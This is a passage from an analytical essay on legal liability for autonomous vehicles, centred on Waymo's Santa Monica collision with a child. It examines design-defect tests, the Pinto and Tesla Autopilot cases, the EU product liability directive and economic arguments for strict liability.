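If both brake equally hard, Waymo's modelled human, who hits the girl at 14 mph, must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car, which hit her at 6 mph. On the assumptions above, the modelled human took about 0.6 seconds to react and could have stopped in time from about 13 mph. A person who reacted more slowly than the Waymo car but drove 4 mph slower would therefore have avoided the collision.

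This supports Koopman well, but only if the human driver is assumed to react quickly. A driver who needed a second and a half to react would have had to approach at less than 8 mph, and probably few people drive that slowly past a queue, even outside a school. At the legal limit of 25 mph, even the modelled human would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, notes that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits that many people ignore near schools. Leonora Camner, a local parent and road-safety campaigner quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, considers speeding and distracted human drivers the most persistent danger to children. She thinks more Waymo cars, along with better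 street design, would make the streets safer. In the same article, leaders of the Teamsters union called for California to suspend Waymo's permit.

Waymo can also object that the 16 mph figure depends on knowing where the girl appeared. Before the collision, nobody knew which gap a child would run through or how far ahead of the car. The next table gives the collision speed for other distances, assuming the same reaction time and braking rate.

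| Approach speed | Child appears 4 m ahead | Child appears 5.9 m ahead | Child appears 8 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 24 mph | 21 mph | 17 mph |
| 17 mph | 13 mph | 6 mph | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

To stop for a child 2 metres ahead, the car would have to be doing 8 mph or less. No useful speed is safe at every distance, so showing that a slower car would have stopped does not by itself show that this one was careless. By that standard, almost every collision with a pedestrian would count as careless driving. Slowing from 25 mph to 10 mph would also lengthen a three-mile trip along streets lined with parked cars from about 7 minutes to 18.

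Koopman's argument does not require that, because it concerns places where the danger is plainly higher than usual. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres of queuing vehicles outside a school takes about 9 extra seconds. At the official values used earlier, that costs a single passenger less than 6 cents, and it is worth doing if it prevents one death in about 250 million such passes. This car had no passenger to delay. It had just dropped somebody off at the school, so there was little excuse for its software to miss the context. The warning signs, including the time of day and the line of vehicles, were present before the girl got out, so identifying them does not require hindsight.

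Koopman is right that the comparison should include the car's approach to the gap, and Waymo's figure of 14 mph does not address this point. It is less clear that the car approached carelessly. That depends on what its sensors could detect on the way, whether its software treated the street beyond the 15 mph zone as an ordinary street, and how often children run out from queues like this one.

### What the investigators have asked for

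NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time and the children nearby. The regulator planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact.

NHTSA's later questions appear in Waymo's published reply. The agency asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars recognise children and groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone. The last figure would help investigators estimate how often a drive through a school zone ends in an injury. The public copy leaves Waymo's answers blank.

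Neither federal investigation appears to have reached a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB released its account on 3 March as preliminary information, and a September version was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. Newton described the NTSB account as concluding that the car had not behaved recklessly, but it contains no such finding. A 9 November Reuters report in Claims Journal mentioned that the NHTSA investigation had been opened in January but gave no outcome.

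NHTSA also asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the agency, had told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human covers roughly the last second. Since five queuing vehicles take up only about 30 metres, the 30-second recording probably begins before the car turned into 24th Street.

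## Defective design as a failure of precaution

If the girl's family sued Waymo over the Santa Monica collision, they could win without proving that anyone at the company had been careless. They could bring a product liability claim that the car's design was defective because its software let it pass a queue outside a school at 17 mph, and propose software that approached more slowly as a safer design. The court would then compare the two designs, rather than comparing Waymo with a careful company as it would in a negligence case.

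*Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles* (Webb, 2016) describes two other kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, such as a badly made tyre, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users how to stay safe. The cars in a fleet usually all run the same software, so a complaint about how one drives is nearly always a complaint about design.

### Two tests for a design

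American courts use two tests for defective design. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out both in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in a case against Tesla. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

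The expectations test works well when a car accelerates by itself in a car park, because everybody knows cars should not do that. It works less well for the Santa Monica car, since few people have a definite idea of how fast a robotaxi should pass a line of waiting parents. Webb notes that courts tend to prefer the risk-utility test for complicated products, and that carmakers routinely argue that their products are complex so that courts will apply it. The expectations test also fits bystanders awkwardly, since the girl had bought nothing from Waymo and may have had no expectations of its software.

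California allows a claimant to use either test. In the leading case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a substitute operator was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber injured him. He argued, among other things, that the loader should have had outriggers to steady it. The California Supreme Court held that he could win by showing that the loader was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. He could also win by showing that its design had caused his injury, unless the maker proved that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers.

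That shift in the burden of proof could matter in Santa Monica. Once the family had shown that the approach speed caused the injury, Waymo would have to justify 17 mph. Driving at 17 mph instead of 15 saves less than two seconds per 100 metres, a benefit that is hard to defend as worth a child's injury. Waymo could fairly answer that 15 mph looks right only in hindsight, and that a design has to suit every street the fleet uses. The family would do better to propose a general rule about queues outside schools, with evidence of how it would affect the rest of the car's driving.

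### How close this is to negligence

The risk-utility test weighs much the same things as the Hand formula, and a reasonable alternative design is a precaution that the maker could have built into the product but didn't. However, the test applies to the product rather than the maker's conduct, so the maker's diligence is no defence. If a company tested its software for years and missed a dangerous fault that a modest redesign would have removed, it could be liable for defective design even if it was not negligent.

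In some states, the two also differ over what the maker could have known. *Barker* let jurors use hindsight to decide whether a design contained "excessive preventable danger". Some courts have gone further and assumed that the maker knew of every danger discovered by the time of trial. On that approach, the contaminated anaesthetic in *Roe v Minister of Health* could count as defective even though nobody in 1947 knew of the danger. In Florida, by contrast, a statute quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) requires courts to use the state of the art "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of loss or injury". Florida courts therefore judge a design ex ante, much as they would in a negligence case, while California courts may judge it partly ex post.

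Webb also asks whether people could bring a product claim if a car killed its passenger to save a busload of children, or did the reverse, and which test would apply. The risk-utility test could apply. The claimant would treat the car's rule for unavoidable collisions as part of its design and propose a different rule, such as always braking in its lane. American carmakers already have to plan for collisions they did not cause. Webb describes *Larsen v. General Motors*, where a head-on crash drove a steering column into the driver's head. The court held that although nobody buys a car to crash it, the maker must take reasonable care over what happens to the people inside in a crash.

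### The Pinto verdict

A company that wants to pass the risk-utility test has good reason to compare designs before choosing one and to record the comparison. Its lawyers may worry that a jury will later read the record as proof that the company put a price on someone's life. If juries do punish companies for such records, the law discourages the same analysis that the test requires, and that would be the main practical threat to managing risk openly.

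The worry goes back to *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a nearly new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 mph, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. According to the appeal court, Ford could have made the fuel tank safe at 34 to 38 mph for $15.30 a car by strengthening the rear structure, adding crush space there, and making two smaller changes.

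Those changes make a fair test of the risk-utility method. The federal safety regulator later counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires up to the middle of 1977, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. If the changes had prevented all 27 deaths, they would have cost about

1,500,000 × $15.30 ÷ 27 ≈ $850,000 per life,

or roughly $6 million today. That is about four times the official value of a life in the early 1970s and less than half the present one. The estimate is rough, because some of the crashes were too fast for the changes to help, and because it leaves out burn injuries and later deaths. It does suggest that a jury could reasonably have called the tank defective without thinking Ford wicked.

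The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld that sum and wrote that Ford's managers had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

Gary Schwartz points out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the *Grimshaw* jury never saw Ford's notorious table of deaths and dollars, which people usually connect with the verdict. Jurors did see crash-test results and an internal recommendation to save $20.9 million by delaying protection for the fuel tanks for some years. They may therefore have been punishing Ford for putting off the repair of a known danger, which is careless by any standard. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, though its record in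 rear-end fires was somewhat worse. He still thought the popular story had some basis, and he reported that defence lawyers are very reluctant to tell a jury that a safety measure cost too much, even though the risk-utility test makes that argument relevant.

A later case fits the popular story better. In a 1973 memo, an engineer at General Motors estimated that fires killed up to 500 people a year in its cars, valued each life at $200,000 and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which came to about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard about the memo in a case brought by six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and awarded them $4.9 billion. The judge reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

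### Mock jurors and the value of a life

The economist Kip Viscusi tested the effect directly in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave almost 500 adults who were eligible for jury service written accounts of a carmaker whose decision against a safety improvement had led to deaths in fires. In some versions the company had done no risk analysis. In others it had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, and Viscusi varied the value placed on each life. Participants treated companies that had done an analysis more harshly than those that had not. They also set larger punitive awards against companies that had used a higher value for each life, apparently because they took that figure as a starting point for the award.

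The second result is perverse. Suppose two companies each decline a redesign that would cost $20 million for every life it saved. The first values a life at $5 million, and the second uses the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. The second company will already have made every improvement costing between $5 million and $13.7 million per life that the first rejected. The second company's cars are therefore safer, yet according to Viscusi's findings, it should expect the larger penalty.

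His participants read short summaries and did not have to agree on an award with eleven others. Judges can also reduce jury awards, and did so in both fire cases. But the General Motors verdict is consistent with the experiment, and the risk is probably greater for driving software than for fuel tanks, because an engineer can choose a tank without writing down the value of a life, while a planner like the one in Google's patent has to contain a number for hitting a pedestrian. A claimant's lawyer would want the jury to see that number.

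Keeping no records gives a company little protection, because a claimant can still propose a safer design and the company will have nothing to show that it ever considered one. It would do better to compare the injuries a design would prevent with those it would cause, where it can. For example, it could weigh the pedestrians whom harder braking would spare against the passengers and following drivers whom it would hurt. Few jurors are likely to find that comparison callous, but it doesn't help when the only drawback of the safer design is added expense or lost time.

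### Uber and Cruise

No American jury seems to have ruled on a death caused by a fully automated car. The best-known death is that of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when an Uber test vehicle hit her. Marchant and Bazzi open *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* with this case and one other. The car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact. At 43 mph the car covered about 115 metres in that time, and it could have stopped in 36 metres, assuming the reaction time and grip used earlier. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the operator behind the wheel was watching a television programme on her phone.

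The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, in 2019, identified several precautions that Uber had not taken. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and it repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. When it recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the accident with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly.

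The Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, which casts doubt on Marchant and Bazzi's view that a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too. Because of that view, they wonder whether holding Uber liable would have set a higher standard for machines than for people. A design claim would in any case have depended on the braking system that Uber switched off. Herzberg's relatives settled with the company within days, so no court considered such a claim. Nobody argued that the car had faced a choice between her and anyone else.

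The Cruise collision in San Francisco in October 2023 initially came closer to a forced choice. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard but hit her as well. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath. The dispute concerned this second manoeuvre, which the recall treated as the defect, and whether Cruise had been open with regulators about the dragging, rather than whom the car should have hit. Staying still would have harmed nobody. Cruise had the same kind of duty as the manufacturer in *Larsen*, to plan for what happens after an impact that somebody else caused.

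*Operational Agency* proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would read Cruise's pull-over rule as evidence of how carefully its developers had thought about people under the car. This is a reasonable first inference, but it can mislead because a careful team sometimes produces a bad design. Product liability exists partly so that victims don't have to prove the developers were careless.

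### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The fullest argument in court about precautions in driving software concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which is not an automated driving system. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator to go at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

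McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (300 metres). The case against Tesla was that the company could have foreseen such a driver and done more to guard against one. In its brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber of Commerce lists three missing technologies.

One precaution was geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee turn it on there. The claimants said that General Motors already restricted its rival system in this way, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. Tesla replied that industry guidance left the driver to decide where to use such a system, and that its design was state of the art for 2019. The Chamber adds that these features were not the custom of the industry.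 If the claimants were right about General Motors, the appeal to custom is as weak here as it was for the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Better monitoring of the driver was another precaution. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla monitored drivers by the pull of their hands on the wheel, which owners could fake by wedging an orange in it. A driver who ignored the warnings received a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot until he put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, one of them on that journey. The claimants' expert Alan Moore proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements, a precaution whose burden on the driver is having to steer for himself that week.

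The last was automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. Tesla said it had designed the braking system for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car at the time would have stopped. The Chamber argues that a more sensitive system would also brake for things that were not there, and that cars behind might hit it. This is a fair point about design, and the same trade-off had led Uber to delay its braking.

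Timing mattered as much as hardware. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. Even if a computer had braked hard half a second later, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 40 mph. A useful warning would have had to come several seconds sooner, and the other two precautions would have taken effect earlier still.

The claimants' case was weakest on causation. Their expert, Missy Cummings, accepted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have picked up his phone without Autopilot. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida nevertheless let the design claims go to trial. She held that the claimants did not have to rule out the possibility that he would have picked it up anyway, and that a driver's carelessness and a defective design can both be substantial causes of the same death.

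In August 2025 the jury assessed the total loss at about $129 million and put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The two sides argued about where Autopilot could operate, how it kept drivers attentive and what it did about obstacles it had already detected, and neither argued that the car should have chosen between victims.

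The punitive award is weaker evidence for Viscusi's worry than its size suggests. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the claim for punitive damages rested on Tesla's public statements and marketing. One Tesla video stated, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. Jurors do not give reasons, but on this account they punished Tesla for overstating what its product could do, rather than for weighing its risks too frankly.

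Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to reverse the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal was listed as pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

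### Settlements without rulings

According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. It has since settled at least two other cases involving deaths.

In 2023, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her car to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The obvious precaution was software that detects when glare has blinded its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA is still investigating whether Tesla's system does this well enough, and says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the problem until immediately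 before impact.

Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in California that same year when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck at 70 mph. His family said Tesla's advertising claims had led him to trust the system too much, and Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial before Tesla settled in September 2026.

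Neither reported dispute involved a choice between victims. The settlements compensated the families but left other carmakers without a ruling on how a camera-based system should handle glare, or on how much a misleading name contributes to a crash. The one large verdict is still under appeal, so American companies have little case law on which precautions their driving software must include.

### Juries, and fleets that pass a test

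Marchant and Bazzi expected in 2020 that juries would judge automated vehicles harshly. They argue that a car with sensors all round and no lapses of attention could arguably have avoided almost any crash, including one that somebody else caused. Manufacturers might then pay more even as crashes fell. In a hypothetical case, human drivers have 100 crashes and the carmaker is liable for 2 of them, while automated cars have 20 crashes and their makers are liable for 10. Crashes fall by 80%, but the makers' bill is five times as large.

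They also list factors that might turn jurors against a company, including hindsight, cost-benefit analysis, exaggerated claims of safety, secrecy and deception. The last three fit *Benavides*. Besides the marketing, Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. But a company can avoid exaggeration and secrecy, so the verdict is less alarming for careful firms than its size suggests. Juries also do not always side with the victim. Marquette University Law School recounts that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking.

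Marchant and Bazzi's other opening case better supports their fear. In 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving Cruise car that had begun to change lanes and then moved back. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors, which owned Cruise, settled with him, and his lawyer said he was satisfied with the terms. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that he would have sued over an ordinary car. They conclude that some policy change is needed to stop liability from holding back safer vehicles.

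Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, proposed a safety standard for designing autonomous vehicles in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so he would judge the design by how the whole fleet performs. If testing before sale showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers, the manufacturer would have met its duty to design them reasonably. It would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk, and Geistfeld suggests doing this by publishing the car's annual insurance cost. Federal regulators could adopt both requirements, and a company that met them would face far fewer claims under state law.

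This would remove much of the uncertainty and let a company defend its design with a safety record instead of a price for a life. Waymo would easily pass on injuries, since its injury crash rate is 82% below that of human drivers. A lower death rate is harder to prove. At the American rate used earlier, one death per 74 million miles, even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 440 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was twice as safe as human drivers. No company could drive that far before selling its first car, so the test would have to rely on injuries or simulations.

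The proposal also has to deal with specific faults in a fleet that is safe overall, the problem Koopman and Widen raise when they object to relying on totals. Geistfeld would keep manufacturers strictly liable when their systems malfunction. If a Waymo car hit a child while passing a stopped school bus, the outcome of the case could depend on whether a court called the August software release a malfunction or part of the remaining risk of a system that worked as designed. Either description would be arguable, because Waymo had intended its cars to keep out of the way of buses but had not intended them to drive past children.

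Telling buyers about risk does not protect pedestrians, who have not agreed to it. Geistfeld therefore keeps a negligence claim against manufacturers whose designs fail to treat bystanders and customers equally. A company whose cars protected their passengers by moving away from trucks and towards small cars, putting other people at greater risk, could still face such a claim even if its fleet passed the test. A court would then have to decide whether a car may favour its own passengers in everyday driving, a question familiar from the dilemmas.

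### The European directive

The European Union's new rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a car or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

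A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, although people may be entitled to expect more or less safety than they actually do. Judges may well compare alternative designs to decide whether a product is defective. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety.

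Manufacturers also stay responsible for software after they sell it. A company normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands, but it loses that defence if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply one that safety required. The directive would therefore cover a release like Waymo's in August 2025 even in a car sold years earlier, provided the car was new enough for the directive to apply. The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so liability, though it does not require fault, still depends partly on what could have been known beforehand. Member states may remove that defence for some kinds of product.

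The directive also helps victims prove a defect. A court can order a company to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that one is likely. Family members who suspected that a driving program was defective would not need to find the error in its code. A company that had recorded why it chose one design over another would have useful evidence to disclose, and the directive provides no punitive damages for a jury to add.

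The directive does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party, such as McGee in the Benavides case, also helped to cause the harm. Under that rule, and on the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole $129 million in compensation, less whatever McGee had already paid them, and could then have tried to recover his share from him. The $129 million is three times the compensation the Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay, but only about half of the jury's total award against Tesla, which included punitive damages.

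## The case for liability without carelessness

The new European directive still requires victims to show that a product was defective. Some lawyers and economists would drop even that requirement and adopt full strict liability, which makes companies pay for all the harm their cars cause.

Strict liability, like a dilemma test, depends on what happened rather than on what the company could have known. But judging a dilemma requires deciding which outcome was right, while a court applying strict liability needs to know only who was hurt, how badly and by whose car. In the tunnel scene, the company compensates the child's family if the car hits the child, or the passenger's family if it hits the tunnel entrance, and neither payment implies that the car should have done the other thing.

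### One precaution under two rules

Replacing negligence with strict liability can change who bears the cost of injuries without changing which precautions a company takes. Suppose a robotaxi company could take a precaution that costs 100 cents per trip and prevents injuries with an expected cost of 80 cents per trip, and that its cars cause no other injuries. Under negligence, the company does not have to take the precaution, because it costs more than the expected harm. The company leaves it out, and the injured people bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the injuries, but it still leaves the precaution out because paying 80 cents is cheaper than spending 100. If the precaution cost 60 cents, the company would take it under either rule.

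The company runs fewer trips if it has to bear the 80 cents. Suppose each trip costs $10 to provide, apart from injuries, and competition keeps fares equal to the company's costs. A thousand people a day would pay $10, but only 900 would pay $10.80.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company take the precaution? | No | No |
| Who bears the 80 cents? | Injured people | The company, which adds it to the fare |
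| Fare | $10.00 | $10.80 |
| Trips per day | 1,000 | 900 |
| Expected harm per day | $800 | $720 |

The 100 passengers who stop travelling valued the trip at less than $10.80, its cost including injuries. Under a negligence rule they travel anyway, because other people bear part of that cost.

This is the argument of Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, who also used taxis as an example. He writes the net benefit of a business like this as

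W = b(y) − y × c(x) − y × l(x),

where y is the number of trips, b(y) is their value to passengers, x is the level of care, c(x) is the cost of providing a trip with that much care, and l(x) is the expected harm per trip. A company that meets the negligence standard never pays l(x), so its fare is only c(x) and it carries too many passengers. Under strict liability the fare is c(x) + l(x), and passengers travel only when the trip is worth its full cost. The difference arises because Shavell's courts judge how carefully a company drives and not how much. He notes that a tax on the activity could correct this without abandoning negligence.

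Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, which would exclude ordinary driving. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, since a common activity causes more total harm than an equally dangerous rare one.

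Liability without carelessness would probably have little effect on the number of robotaxi trips. At the average American death rate and the official value of a life, road deaths cost about 16 cents per mile. If robotaxis reduced deaths by as much as Waymo's cars have reduced injury crashes, which nobody has yet shown, that would fall to about 3 cents. Non-fatal injuries would add to the cost, but the total would still be a small part of a taxi fare. Shavell's argument matters more for a system that remains dangerous even when its maker takes every reasonable precaution.

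### What courts cannot check

As Calabresi's followers argue, strict liability may also improve precautions by rewarding companies for finding ones that no court has demanded. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that the safety of a driverless car depends on many decisions that courts are poorly placed to assess, such as whether its sensors should detect black ice and how thoroughly to test a new material. Under strict liability, the company still compares burden with risk, as Hand did, but uses its own engineers and data.

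Victims would also avoid the expense of proving what the software should have done. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, imagines a pedestrian, Mrs Arnold, who darts in front of a driverless car. To win under the risk-utility test, she might have to show that the car, which stops in 15 feet, could have stopped in 12 at a reasonable cost. She would need an engineer to show this was feasible and probably an economist to show it was worth the money, and the company would bring its own experts. For a minor injury like the one in Santa Monica, the experts could easily cost more than the claim was worth.

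Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, replies that negligence law can already handle robot crashes. His title adapts the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident. He also calls strict product liability a "zombie regime", a harsher version of Choi's point that courts mostly decide product cases by reasonableness.

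Vladeck's account of Toyota partly supports Casey. Tens of thousands of people complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves, and engineers could not find a specific defect. An Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million in one case, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury claims. But those claimants could point to a pattern of similar complaints, and the doctrine is less useful to the victim of a failure that has happened only once.

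Vladeck would apply strict liability only to failures of that kind, which are rare, inexplicable and impossible to trace to a defect. In his example, the designers have programmed the car to avoid hitting people, whatever the consequences. When Mrs Arnold darts out again, it could swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers would probably survive, or brake as hard as it can. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. This is contrary to its programming, but jurors might still find braking gently sensible because it protected the passengers and avoided a collision with the car behind. Under Vladeck's proposal, she would receive compensation without anyone having to settle that dilemma.

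Vladeck gives four reasons for the proposal. People injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation, manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices, everyone saves on litigation, and predictable liability may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for fault. The first reason fits Mrs Arnold poorly, since she ran in front of the car. The third is weaker than it looks, because the parties could still argue about whether a failure was inexplicable or the car had worked as designed. Vladeck would make the companies that built the car, its parts and its software jointly liable, to avoid a further argument about which of them was responsible.

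### Paying for other people's mistakes

In *The End of Accidents*, Wansley (2021) proposes a much broader rule, which he calls contact responsibility. A company would be responsible for every crash in which its car touched another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault, cause or the other party's negligence. Wansley argues that the most advanced driverless cars rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that other people cause. If companies escape liability whenever someone else was careless, they have little reason to prevent those crashes.

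Suppose, with invented figures, that better software would cost $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of injuries to drivers who run red lights into robotaxis. If courts put 80% of the blame on those drivers, the company could save at most $600,000 in compensation, so it would not buy the software. Under Wansley's rule, it would save the full $3 million and would buy it. A court applying the Hand formula could also call the software a reasonable precaution, just as Hand expected barge owners to guard against hurried tugs. But dividing the blame would still weaken the company's incentive.

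The drawback of the rule is that it would also compensate careless people. A drunk driver who rear-ended a stopped robotaxi could claim from its operator, even if no affordable technology would have prevented the crash. The motorcyclist whom police blamed for running into the Cruise car in 2017 would have had a claim without needing a settlement.

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, also want the makers of highly automated vehicles to bear substantial financial responsibility for accidents. They model this on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not the employer was careless. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* explains their reasoning that as automated vehicles come to dominate the roads, careless drivers will become a minor cause of accidents, so a system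 designed around them will make little sense. That may eventually be true, but until then people will cause many of the crashes involving driverless cars, as Wansley says. Anyone designing a scheme for the transition has to decide whether manufacturers should pay for those crashes as well.

### When two driverless cars collide

Shavell found a weakness in ordinary strict liability for crashes between driverless cars. It leaves each owner facing only half the cost of a collision, the same share as with no liability. If two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, the total loss is $50,000. Each manufacturer compensates the owner of the other car and recovers the money through a mileage fee. Each owner therefore receives $25,000 after a crash but pays fees that reflect a $25,000 loss. With no liability, each would have borne their own $25,000 loss.

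In Shavell's example, a safety improvement costs $1,000 and prevents 0.025 collisions. It saves society

0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250,

so it is worth buying. But it saves the owner only $625, so the owner doesn't buy it. Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay the damages to the state. Each owner then bears their own loss as well as the fee, and faces the full $50,000. Injured people would rely on their own insurance. Both sides would have a reason to hide a collision, but Shavell expects electronic records to prevent this.

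Shavell's claim that ordinary strict liability adds nothing depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. They would then pay more for a safer car, which would give manufacturers a reason to build one even without liability. If buyers cannot tell, making manufacturers pay would do more good than his model implies. The problem is also much smaller when a car hits a pedestrian, because the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm and a company that compensates them bears close to the full cost of the collision. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's own carelessness, may work tolerably well in these cases.

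### Safer cars and careless pedestrians

Marchant and Lindor (2012) warned that liability could hold back autonomous vehicles even if they reduced accidents. In the invented example, strict liability removes 100 robotaxi trips a day, along with the $80 of harm expected from them. But some of those passengers may drive instead. If robotaxis cause 82% less harm than human drivers, a human-driven trip carries about $4.40 of expected harm. Total harm would rise if more than 18 of the 100 passengers drove themselves, and fall if nearly all of them walked, took a bus or stayed at home.

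Abbott would remove this distortion by judging safer machines under negligence, as courts already judge human drivers. Shavell answers that strict liability could apply to every kind of vehicle, which would raise the price of human driving by more than the price of a robotaxi. That would be fairer to the safer technology but require a much larger change in the law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against creating special legal regimes for new technologies, because established companies tend to shape such regimes and the regimes can lock in early designs. This objection applies more strongly to a scheme like Abraham and Rabin's than to a general rule for all vehicles.

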